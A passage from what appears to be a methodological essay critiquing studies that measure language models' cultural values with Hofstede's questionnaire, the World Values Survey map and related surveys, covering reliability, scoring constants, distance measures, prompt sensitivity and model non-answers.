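The owners of the questionnaire allow free academic use on certain conditions. In *Research and VSM*, Geert Hofstede BV asks researchers to study one of Hofstede's main books first, and to use the VSM only to compare matched samples from two or more societies. Researchers may not use it to compare individuals, occupations or organisations, or to study a single country on its own. An individual's answers reflect both the person and the society they grew up in, and the scores cannot separate the two.

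Matched samples are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. Hofstede describes a study in which two researchers gave an Arabic version of the questionnaire to 329 students at the University of Sharjah, who came from seven Arab societies. The researchers compared the students' scores with those of IBM employees in the Arab countries around 1970, and were surprised that they didn't match. Hofstede called this comparing apples with oranges, and added that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries rather than the published scores. The students from the seven societies could reasonably be compared with each other. The usual model study makes the same mistake by comparing a model's score with a country's published score, and a model is even less comparable to the people behind that score than the students were.

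It is unclear how a researcher could follow the rules with a model. The VSM manual recommends at least 50 respondents per country, but 50 replies from one model are more like one person answering 50 times than a sample of a society. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked each question up to 12 times, changing only the temperature and a general instruction, about 87% of the replies to a question matched the most common one.

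Comparing several models supplies the missing second group, but the dimensions describe how countries differ, and nobody has shown that models differ along the same dimensions. Comparing one model's answers in several languages is closer to the original design, though a difference may come from the translation. Geert Hofstede BV posts translations from researchers on its *VSM 2013* page but does not check their quality.

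The closest equivalent to a matched sample is to have one model answer, with the same wording and settings, as two described people who differ only in nationality, such as a 30-year-old nurse from Egypt and a 30-year-old nurse from the United States. This is useful for measuring how the model portrays the difference between Egyptians and Americans, but it doesn't measure any culture of the model's own. A model answering without an assigned nationality is a single group, and the questionnaire's owners rule out using it on only one group.

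These rules are for surveys of people, and a questionnaire can be useful for purposes its makers never intended. But anyone who uses this one on language models has to show that it works for them, and the evidence that it works is not reassuring even for people.

### How well does it work on people?

Gerlach and Eriksson analysed answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries, collected in 2019 and 2020. Their survey included the VSM 2013 questions for individualism, power distance and indulgence. They checked whether the four questions for each dimension measured the same thing, and whether the resulting scores agreed with Hofstede's published scores.

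The first check used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the questions in a scale move together. If the four power distance questions all measure power distance, a country that scores high on one should tend to score high on the other three. When the questions are put on a common scale, alpha for four questions is 4r / (1 + 3r), where r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha is 1 if the questions are perfectly correlated, 0 if their average correlation is zero, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Researchers usually look for at least 0.70, which requires an average correlation of about 0.37.

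| | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, everyone | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.31 |
| Average correlation between questions that this implies | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Alpha, female students aged 18 to 28 | 0.13 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with published country scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

*The second row follows from the formula above; the other figures are from Gerlach and Eriksson.*

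None of the scales comes near the usual standard. Countries that scored high on one power distance question tended, if anything, to score low on the others. The new scores also agree poorly with the published ones. A correlation of 0.17 means the published scores account for about 3% of the variation in the new ones.

About 79% of the participants were students, so they were not a cross-section of their countries. Many probably had little experience of bosses, which is a drawback for a questionnaire largely about work. But the samples did reproduce national differences in another set of values. Across 46 countries, the participants' autonomy scores correlated at 0.65 with scores from the World Values Survey, which interviews people of all kinds. Alpha was also only a little higher for the young women, a more uniform group that was better matched across countries, than for the full sample,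 so the use of students is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Hofstede had faced this criticism before. In 2001 Paul Spector and colleagues reported poor alphas, some negative, for the 1994 version of the questionnaire in 23 countries. Hofstede replied in 2002 that the country scores were well established as valid, so the scales had to be reliable too, and suggested that badly matched samples might explain the poor alphas. Spector and a colleague then adjusted for the make-up of the samples, but the alphas did not improve.

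The first part of Hofstede's answer is logically sound, since validity requires reliability. A scale can also predict something well even if its questions have little to do with each other. But the argument needs evidence that the VSM 2013, this version of the questionnaire, gives valid scores. Most of the evidence for Hofstede's dimensions comes from other versions or other instruments, and Gerlach and Eriksson's correlations are evidence against the validity of the VSM 2013.

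A 2012 meta-analysis by Vas Taras and colleagues pooled earlier attempts to replicate Hofstede's scores and found that the results matched his original country differences fairly closely, although the match weakened over time. It may have weakened because national cultures have changed since the 1970s, or because the later instruments measured something slightly different. Gerlach and Eriksson add that journals may have been less willing to publish failed replications, which would make the match look better than it was.

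These findings suggest that the new questions are a bigger problem than the original idea. The IBM version of the power distance scale had an alpha of 0.84. Of the four questions that replaced it in the VSM 2013, only the one about having two bosses resembles an original question, and it had by far the highest correlation with the published power distance scores, at 0.54. Gerlach and Eriksson recommend other instruments. They also cite a study of 47 countries that failed to reproduce the masculinity and uncertainty avoidance dimensions. Minkov, who co-wrote that study, had produced the VSM 2013 manual with Hofstede.

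A poor match between a language model's scores and Hofstede's may be due to the questionnaire rather than the model. If a model perfectly reproduced the answers of Gerlach and Eriksson's participants in each country, its power distance scores would still have a correlation of only 0.17 with the published ones, and a researcher would probably conclude that the model misrepresented most of the world.

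### What researchers concluded about models

Arora and colleagues were among the first to try Hofstede's questions on language models. The three multilingual models they tested predated chatbots and could not hold a conversation, so the researchers turned the questions into sentences with a missing word, such as "important" or "unimportant", and had the models fill the gap in 13 languages. The scores varied between languages but matched the survey results only weakly. Later researchers asked models the questions directly.

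In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) questioned ChatGPT in early 2023 about the average American, Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish person. They asked in English, using two wordings, and also in the local language for every country except the United States. They concluded that ChatGPT aligned well with American culture and adapted less well to the others, and that asking in English reduced the differences between cultures in its answers.

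They set C to zero for every dimension. Then, for each country, they ranked the six dimensions by ChatGPT's scores and by the published scores, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. This comparison depends on the constants. For the first English wording, the United States had the highest rank correlation, 0.70. ChatGPT's lowest American score was −60, for long-term orientation, which also has the lowest published American score. If C were 100 for that dimension alone, the same answers would give it a score of 40, the second highest of the six, and the correlation would drop to about 0.06.

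Six dimensions are also very few points for a correlation. Even the correlation of 0.70 had a p-value of 0.12, so unrelated rankings would correlate at least that strongly, in either direction, about one time in eight. The second English wording gave a correlation of 0.41.

The claim that English flattens cultural differences does not depend on C, because it concerns gaps between countries on the same dimension. But the paper's scores give the claim little support. Among the four countries other than the United States, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was the same in the local languages as in the first English wording on three of the six dimensions, wider on two, and narrower on one.

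Masoud and colleagues handled the constants better. They did not know the constants behind the published scores, so they compared only the order of three regions (the United States, China and the Arab countries). They put the questions to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling each model to answer as a person from one of the regions. For each dimension they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model puts the regions in the published order and −1 if it reverses them.

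The averages were −0.73 for Llama 2, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for GPT-4. The paper describes GPT-4 as uniquely able to adapt to cultural nuances, particularly Chinese ones, but an average of 0.11 is hard to distinguish from the zero expected of random ordering. The claim about China rests on GPT-4 placing China correctly on four of the six dimensions, while it misplaced the United States and the Arab countries on all six. A random order puts a given region in the right place a third of the time, so it would get four or more of six placements right about one time in ten. One such result among nine combinations of model and region is unsurprising.

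The constants therefore no longer matter in this study, but too little data remains to conclude much. The target is also less reliable than it looks. Masoud and colleagues treat the published order as the result of the 2013 questionnaire, but Gerlach and Eriksson note that the country data do not come from the revised versions.

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, five American and five Chinese, to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The models included GPT-4o and several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They reported that every model's answers shifted every country towards moderate values. The models aligned best with the United States, by a wide margin, and GLM-4, a small Chinese model, had the best alignment of the ten.

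Their formula includes C, but they also rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100 before subtracting them from the published scores. They do not give the rescaling formula, which could greatly affect the differences. Without C, the power distance formula ranges from −240 to 240. If a researcher compressed that whole range into 0 to 100, a raw score of 12.5 would become 52.6, and a gap of 48 points between two countries would shrink to 10. Every country would then appear near the middle, even if the model distinguished sharply between them. If the researcher instead stretched the range of scores the models actually gave to fill 0 to 100, the countries would look further apart. The "moderate middle" may still be a real tendency. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, who also used many questions from the World Values Survey, found that ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics.

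Sukiennik and colleagues noticed that a country near the average of all countries, such as India, will look well aligned even when the model's answers don't depend on the country. They corrected for this with a "deviation ratio", which is the distance between a country's published scores and the average country's, divided by the distance between the country's published scores and the model's. A higher ratio means better alignment. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, Germany 1.13 and Bangladesh, the lowest, 0.59.

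A model that gave the average country's scores every time would get a ratio of exactly 1 for every country, a baseline the paper does not mention. Only five of the 20 countries exceeded 1, and three of those, Japan, India and Spain, did so by 0.03 or less. Taken at face value, this means the models' scores were no closer to most countries' scores than the average would have been. But the ratio still depends on subtracting a model's scores from published ones, so the problem with the constants affects it too. Another choice of C or another way of rescaling could change the order of the countries.

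The published scores can also change. Sukiennik and colleagues took most of theirs from Hofstede's website and filled the gaps with scores from The Culture Factor, a consultancy that works with Hofstede's dimensions. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the American score for individualism fell considerably because the consultancy adopted the results of a 2017 study. A model's measured distance from the United States on individualism therefore depends on which list of scores a researcher uses.

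All the models in these studies have since been replaced, and current ones might give different results, but the difficulties with the constants and the scales would remain. A researcher can fairly use the VSM only to test whether a model, answering as people from different countries, separates them in the direction published studies would predict. Even then, the source of a wrong answer is hard to find because Hofstede's published data give only the six totals for each country, so Arora and colleagues had no human answers to the separate questions to compare with their models' answers. The World Values Survey does publish its results question by question.

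## What can the World Values Survey tell us about a language model?

The World Values Survey (WVS) avoids two of the problems with Hofstede's questionnaire. Researchers have its results for each question, and they can apply the same calculation to a model's answers and a country's, so they don't need an unknown constant.

### Interviews, samples and waves

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the survey in 1981. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that it has since questioned more than 450,000 people in 120 countries. According to WVS Indonesia, each national team translates the same core questionnaire and draws a sample that should represent at least 95% of the country's population aged 18 and over. Interviewers then usually visit people at home and record their answers on paper or a computer.

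The surveys come in waves, about five years apart. Wave 7 officially ran from 2017 to 2022, but the organisers kept it open until April 2024, when they added interviews from India and Uzbekistan. A sister project, the European Values Study, asks many of the same questions. The two projects' joint file for that period covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

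Wave 8 began in Canada and Thailand in January 2024, and the World Values Survey (2025) hopes to include more than 80 countries. In South Africa, interviewers questioned 4,000 adults in seven languages in late 2024. The wave is expected to finish by the end of 2028, according to the final report on the South African project, Alexander's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. European interviews started only in December 2025 (European Values Study, *Survey 2026*). The model studies described here therefore use human answers from wave 7 or earlier.

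### From ten questions to a map

The best-known comparisons use only ten of the survey's questions, the ones behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots each country as a point. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this axis as a measure of how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right, and concerns how free people are to plan their lives without regard to family obligations.

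The ten items cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, national pride, which goals a country should put first, and which qualities children should learn. Researchers turn the answers into a map in three steps.

First they standardise the answers, because some scales run from 1 to 4 and others from 1 to 10. For each question, they subtract the overall mean and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. Suppose that country averages on the God question have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The Dutch average of 3.74 would then become −1.63, and the Egyptian average of 9.96 become 1.48.

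The second step is principal component analysis. Answers to the ten questions are correlated. For example, people in countries where God matters a lot also tend to disapprove of abortion. The analysis finds the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that captures as much of the variation as possible. This is the first component, PC1. The second, PC2, is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with PC1, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Researchers may also rotate the components so that each question counts mainly towards one of them.

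Finally, they rescale the components to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country that is average on every question scores zero on both components, so it sits at (0.38, −0.01). A country with component scores of 1 and −0.5 sits at about (2.19, −0.82).

Nguyen and Ahmad ran the analysis on country averages, as in the example above, while *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* ran it on 393,536 individual responses and then averaged the scores by country. In the second analysis, the two components captured only 39% of the variation between people. According to a page from the Swedish university KTH, the two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation between countries. The figures are compatible, because averaging removes the differences within each country. But both teams applied the same rescaling constants to components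 they had calculated differently, so a distance of one unit may not mean the same thing on both maps.

### Placing a model among countries

To add a model to the map, Tao and colleagues asked it the ten questions and told it to reply only with a number or an option. They standardised its answers with the survey's means and standard deviations, applied the weights from the human data, and rescaled the result. They averaged the positions from their ten phrasings. The model's distance from a country is the length of the straight line between their points.

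This comparison treats the model as a single respondent among national averages. The trust question, for example, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. People within a country disagree, so its average falls between the two answers. A model at temperature zero picks one answer, and unless rewording the question changes that answer, the model is counted as if it were a country where everyone agreed. Models can therefore land far from any country. In Nguyen and Ahmad's 2026 replication, two small Chinese models fell beyond the top edge of the chart.

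Reducing ten answers to two numbers can also put quite different sets of answers at the same point. Happiness and trust both raise a respondent's self-expression score, so a happy, distrustful person can get the same position as a less happy, trusting one. A model placed next to Finland may still disagree with most Finns on several questions.

### What the comparisons found

Tao and colleagues used English prompts to compare five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and May 2024, with 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from those from African and Islamic ones. The table leaves out GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew it before the team could try all ten phrasings.

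| Model | Nearest country | Distance | Farthest country | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden | 0.24 | Jordan | 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | Australia | 0.86 | Jordan | 4.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands | 0.21 | Jordan | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland | 0.20 | Jordan | 4.10 |

Nguyen and Ahmad give the GPT models' average position as (3.35, 0.50), far to the right of an average country and slightly above it. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the other axis, with no trend from older models to newer ones. (Telling a model which country to speak for usually brought it closer to that country.)

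The paper suggests three possible causes: the English prompts, the selection of training text, and the values of developers in the United States. The results don't show how much each contributed. "American" would be a loose description of these models, because three of the four were closest to a country in northern Europe. On the God question alone, the Dutch and American averages are three points apart. The developers' values could still be a cause, since the staff of a technology company may not think like average Americans.

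Whether the lean is a fault is also debatable. Tao and colleagues call it a cultural bias. The World Values Survey observes that countries tend to move towards the upper right of the map as they become richer and better educated, and calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression". People who disagree about where a model should be on the map will not settle the matter by measuring its position more carefully.

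*Which Humans?*, by Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023), reached a similar conclusion with a different method. According to an overview in Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), it used World Values Survey questions, 100 sampled replies and the fixation index, a statistic from genetics that compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. In Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, the models' responses were outliers among human data from around the world, and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

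These two findings are compatible because every model has a nearest country, however far away that country is. GPT-4's nearest country on the map was more than four times as far away as GPT-4o's. A headline that a model "thinks like" some nation is therefore incomplete without the distance between them.

GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset by Esin Durmus and colleagues (2023), allows comparisons on more concrete issues. It draws on the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, another long-running international poll, and records what share of people in each country chose each answer. The researchers compared these shares with the probabilities a model gives to the options, so they did not have to reduce either to an average. Nguyen and Ahmad report that the gaps persisted even when models were prompted to represent a particular country.

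*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models built for one region do better there. It compared six models made for India, such as Sarvam-M and Nanda, with six general ones, including GPT-4o. The researchers placed the models on the map and asked them 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indian and American opinion diverges, along with Indian and American items from CulturalBench and NormAd.

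The Indian models matched India no better than the general ones did. Developers made some of them by training general models further on Indian text, and in some cases this training made the match worse. An average American was closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models were. This suggests the models had not simply copied American opinion, since that would have made them as close to India as Americans are.

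Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially for the first stage of training. They compared finished models and did not vary the training text, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The evidence about customs is weaker than the evidence about values. It rests on only 46 Indian questions from CulturalBench and 29 from NormAd, so one answer changes a score by two or three percentage points.

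### Matching the average without matching the people

Besides distance on the map, researchers can use the mean squared difference to score how close a model is to a country. They convert each scale to run from 0 to 1, subtract the country's average answer from the model's, square the result, and average over all the questions. This measure uses every question directly but ignores how much people within the country disagree.

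Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution of the model's answers with that of people's answers. If p is the share of the model's replies that pick an option and q is the share of people who pick it, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all options. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model more often picks options that few people choose.

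Suppose a country is split over a question with five options. Model A always gives the middle answer, while model B's answers are spread much like the population's but lean slightly towards option 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 35% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 3.0 | | |
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 0 | 1.61 |
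| Model B | 45% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

*An invented example. On a scale from 0 to 1, model B's mean is 0.1 below the country's, and 0.1 squared is 0.01.*

Model A is a perfect match by squared difference but far worse than model B by KL divergence, because it never gives the answers that 80% of people chose. Likewise, the model that always answers 7 to the God question has a squared difference from the American average of only about 0.001, but a KL divergence of about 2.8.

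Swapping the two spreads changes the KL divergence, and would make model A's score infinite because the formula would divide by zero. Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which avoids both problems by comparing each spread with the average of the two. Neither measure accounts for how far apart the options are, so replying 2 instead of 1 can count as much as replying 5 instead of 1. Some studies instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the replies would have to move along the scale for the two spreads to match.

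### Do the answers fit together as people's do?

All these measures take questions one at a time or add them up, so they miss how people's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the average and spread of answers to both questions while correlating them in a way that no population does.

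Libovický tested this with four small models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The study used 143 questions from wave 7, in English, German and Czech. It left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and made others less personal by replacing "your life" with "human life". The human answers came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

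Each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, and Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent. Some prompts asked for only a number, while others asked for a justification first. The study also compared greedy decoding, the equivalent of temperature zero, with random sampling.

To see how answers to different questions were related, Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, about 10,000 pairs. He calculated these correlations across respondents for people and across conversations for a model. The "self-correlation distance" combines the differences between two such sets of correlations into one number. The scale has no obvious meaning, so he compared the models' distances with those between real populations.

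| Comparison | Mean squared difference | KL divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 | 0.07 or 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 0.36 or 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Mistral and United States | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 and United States | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |

*Both models answered in English, with a justification first and random sampling. The two KL figures for each pair of countries depend on which country comes first.*

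Germany and Iran had the largest mean squared difference of any two countries. By the same measure, Mistral was about as close to the United States as some Western countries are to each other. But the correlations between Mistral's answers differed from the American pattern by 1.62, while no two human populations differed by more than 0.95. Llama 3's average answers were a worse match, but the correlations between its answers were more like those of a human population.

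Mistral's answers were too consistent with each other. The paper's measure of overall correlation between answers was 2.80 for Mistral and 1.66 for Americans. If that measure and the self-correlation distance share a scale, a model with uncorrelated answers would be at most 1.66 from the American pattern, which is hardly worse than Mistral's distance of 1.62. One possible reason for the excess consistency is that each conversation contained the model's earlier answers, so a conversation that started out conservative may have stayed that way.

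Libovický writes that the models were consistently farther from people than people were from each other. This is true of every comparison with the United States, but a few of the detailed results are exceptions. For example, Llama 3, when questioned in German, was 0.89 from the Chinese pattern, which is within the human range.

The settings mattered as much as the choice of model. When Mistral gave a justification first but used greedy decoding, its mean squared difference from the United States rose from 0.022 to 0.188, far more than the gap between Germany and Iran. Sampling brought all four models closer to the American averages under both kinds of English prompt. This may be partly because averaging many varied replies pulls a model's score towards the middle of the scale, where the average of a divided population also tends to be.

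This matters for the map because Tao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and asked for answers without reasons. Libovický recommends sampling at least 100 times and asking for a justification first, partly because this is closer to how people use chatbots. That is a better argument than the closer match with survey data, since a method isn't more accurate just because it makes a model's answers more like Americans'. Justifications also worsened the match in at least one case, more than doubling EuroLLM's mean squared difference from the United States, from 0.059 to 0.125, when sampling in English.

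In the same study, the models were not always closest to Western countries. With number-only prompts in English and random sampling, EuroLLM, a model designed for European languages, was closer to Iran (0.045) than to the United States (0.059) or Germany (0.081).

Models of this size are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so we can learn little about those systems from the figures. But the problem with the measures does not depend on the model. It is most serious for anyone who wants to use a model in place of survey respondents, because social scientists often study how opinions correlate. It matters less to someone who only wants to know which way a model leans.

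### Do the questions mean the same everywhere?

Political scientists disagree about whether the countries on the map are comparable with each other, let alone with a model. For example, the item on petitions counts towards self-expression. Where signing a petition is dangerous, an independent-minded person may never have done it, and will score lower than an equally independent-minded Dane.

Researchers look for such problems by testing for "measurement invariance". They usually assume that an underlying value, such as self-expression, shapes a person's answers to several questions. They then check whether each question is tied to that value equally closely in every country, and whether people in different countries who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average. If those answers differ, a difference between two national averages may come from the questions rather than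 from people's values.

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods ran such tests on both of the map's axes in 2015. Seminar slides from LCSR (2015), a Russian social research laboratory, summarise their results as "poor fit, non-invariance". An online methods text, *Chapter 3 Measurement Invariance*, cites their study and a later one by Sokolov as evidence that Inglehart's value scales are not comparable across all countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes an earlier attempt to test the self-expression scale, in which the statistical models produced no solution because the countries differed so much.

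Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, rejected the test itself. They argued that patterns among country averages exist in their own right and need not match the patterns among individuals. On this view, a scale is valid if it correlates with other variables as a theory predicts. The map does well by this standard, since countries' positions correlate with prosperity, education, life expectancy and birth rates. The journal version, *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), makes the stronger claim that the parts of a scale can completely fail to correlate among individuals and still have powerful links at the country level.

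Part of the disagreement is about what a value score represents. If it measures a single underlying cause of people's answers, those answers should rise and fall together. If it is an index that researchers define by adding up its parts, they don't have to, just as rent and bread prices can move separately in a cost-of-living index. Welzel and colleagues (2021) took the second view. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that ignoring failed tests can substantially distort conclusions, and gave two examples. They also objected that Welzel and colleagues had not given enough theoretical reason to treat values as an index. Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, question the assumption that a failed test shows that the items mean different things in different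 countries.

If the critics are right, GPT-4o's distances of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan are hard to interpret. Some of the distance between Finland and Jordan would come from differences in how the questions work in each country, and the model's distances would contain the same error. A researcher could avoid the shared axes by comparing answers to one question in one country, but could then no longer rank countries by their closeness to the model.

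Welzel and Inglehart's defence supports the countries' positions but gives little support to the model's. It relies on links between national averages and other facts about nations, such as birth rates and life expectancy, which a model doesn't have. Welzel and Inglehart also accept that the items may not correlate at the individual level, yet Tao and colleagues calculate the model's position as if it were an individual. By Welzel and Inglehart's standard, a model's position would be meaningful if it predicted something else about the model, such as the advice it gives. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that it does, even though people's survey answers have predicted some of their behaviour.

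## Do a model's survey answers hold when the question is asked differently?

Researchers measure a model's distance from Finland or Jordan using survey questions with a particular wording and order of answer options. Several teams have varied such details while keeping the questions' meaning the same, to see how much models' answers change.

### Reversing the answer options

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five large models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. The researchers varied the direction of the scale. For a question about how important religion is in your life, 1 meant "very important" and 4 "not at all important" in one version, and the reverse in another. They also varied whether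 the model had to reply with the option's number or its words. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs.

All five models changed some of their answers. Khan and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions produces an average shift of about that size. Because the countries' answers are close together, such a shift can change which country is nearest to the model.

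However, the comparison is limited because 0.114 measures how much countries differ, not how much people's answers change when a survey reverses the scale. Reversing the scale also changes both the order of the options and the meaning of the numbers, so it cannot separate a tendency to pick the first option from a tendency to pick the number 1.

One remedy is to present the answer scale in both orders. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore reversed it for half of their samples. This removes the order effect from the average, but the average still may not reflect an opinion. A model that always picks the first option would average exactly 0.5 over the two orders, the same as a model that consistently gave moderate answers.

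Some of the instability comes from how researchers extract the model's answer. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), methods that used the probabilities of the option labels gave little agreement between original and reversed scales, whatever the size of the model. Agreement was highest when the software allowed only valid options, or when the model wrote freely and the researchers classified the text afterwards. Models with one to three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) often gave contradictory answers. Spelling can matter too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes models whose answers to World Values Survey questions sometimes changed depending on whether "God" was capitalized, or whether the question used "organisation" or "organization".

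### How much noise is too much?

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure this instability for twelve models on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. They wrote 30 prompts by combining three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen". The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one included phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told the model to answer "directly and decisively". They also asked each question ten times with one fixed prompt to see how much the answers varied by chance.

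They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each pair of model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten answers to the fixed prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. Nguyen and Ahmad consider the answer too noisy to interpret when the value is above 1.

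For example, GPT-4o-mini's answers on national pride, on a scale from 1 ("very proud") to 4 ("not at all proud"), varied by 0.32 by chance and by 0.51 across prompts, while the models' averages differed by 0.70. The ratio is (0.32 + 0.51) / 0.70, or about 1.19, so this answer fails. The paper gives 1.18, presumably because it rounded later. In all, 49 of 117 pairs (42%) failed, and the worst ratio was 5.56.

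The formula makes failure easier than the paper's wording suggests. The paper calls the sum a "conservative upper bound" on the noise, which is conservative for certifying an answer as reliable but not for counting failures. Independent sources of variation partly cancel out, so the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o-mini, this gives √(0.32² + 0.51²) = 0.60 and a ratio of 0.86, which passes. Across the paper's full results, the same change reduces the number of failures from 49 to about 37. The OpenAI models also ran at their usual temperature in both experiments, so the 0.51 already includes some of the chance variation that the formula adds again.

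"Signal" here means the spread between models, not between countries. On the question about God, that spread was 1.90 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, varied by 1.78 across the prompts and only just passed. But the Egyptian and Dutch averages are more than six points apart, so for most answers a variation of that size would not affect which of the two the model was closer to. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be close to zero and even the slightest variation would count as failure. The ratio therefore shows whether a researcher can tell one model from the others with a single reply, not whether they can tell which country the model resembles.

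Averaging over many prompts reduces random noise, but researchers still have to choose the prompts. Changing only a prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map. For comparison, Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o 4.10 units from Jordan, the farthest country. Other models hardly moved, and Qwen2.5-3B shifted by at most 0.11 units.

Qwen2.5-3B was one of the steadiest models in the study, with no ratio above 0.94, but its consistent answers matched no country. It was one of two models plotted beyond the top edge of the chart. Larger models were not necessarily steadier. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on two. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may have phrased its replies in more varied ways, which their software could have wrongly counted as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

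The paper's "sign-flip rate" can also be high when a model's answers change only slightly, because it counts any difference from the answer to the first prompt, even a change from 8 to 9. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 86% because 25 of the other 29 prompts produced a different answer from the first, but the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

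### When a model will not pick an option

The map needs answers to all ten questions, so two of the twelve models have no position on it. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that these gaps are not random. Developers train models to be careful with contested topics, which are the topics that separate countries on the map.

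They describe these refusals as categorical because each occurred under all 30 prompts, run at temperature zero for these two models. In the repeated runs at temperature 1, however, Llama answered the question on homosexuality three times out of ten and AceGPT answered the one on national pride five times out of ten, so a refusal can be just the most likely of several replies.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often declined the original wording, "How important is God in your life?" The median noise-to-signal ratio was 1.45 with the new wording and fell to 0.95 when they went back to the original.

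Many researchers instead use prompts meant to make the model choose an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied this practice with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that uses people's agreement with 62 statements to place them on a left-right and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Each statement has four possible answers, none of them neutral. Ten of twelve earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models used such prompts.

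Without that pressure, four of the ten models tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant one gave invalid answers about a quarter of the time. Of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were outright refusals. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt produced valid answers from some models. But GPT-4 still gave few or none, and the Llama 2 models, which had complied with plainer instructions, stopped answering.

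Röttger and colleagues argue that the side a model takes when forced to is poor evidence about the model if it would not take a side by default. This seems right for claims about a model's opinions in ordinary conversation. It is less convincing for tasks where the model has to choose, such as ranking job applicants, because the forced answer is then close to the behaviour that matters.

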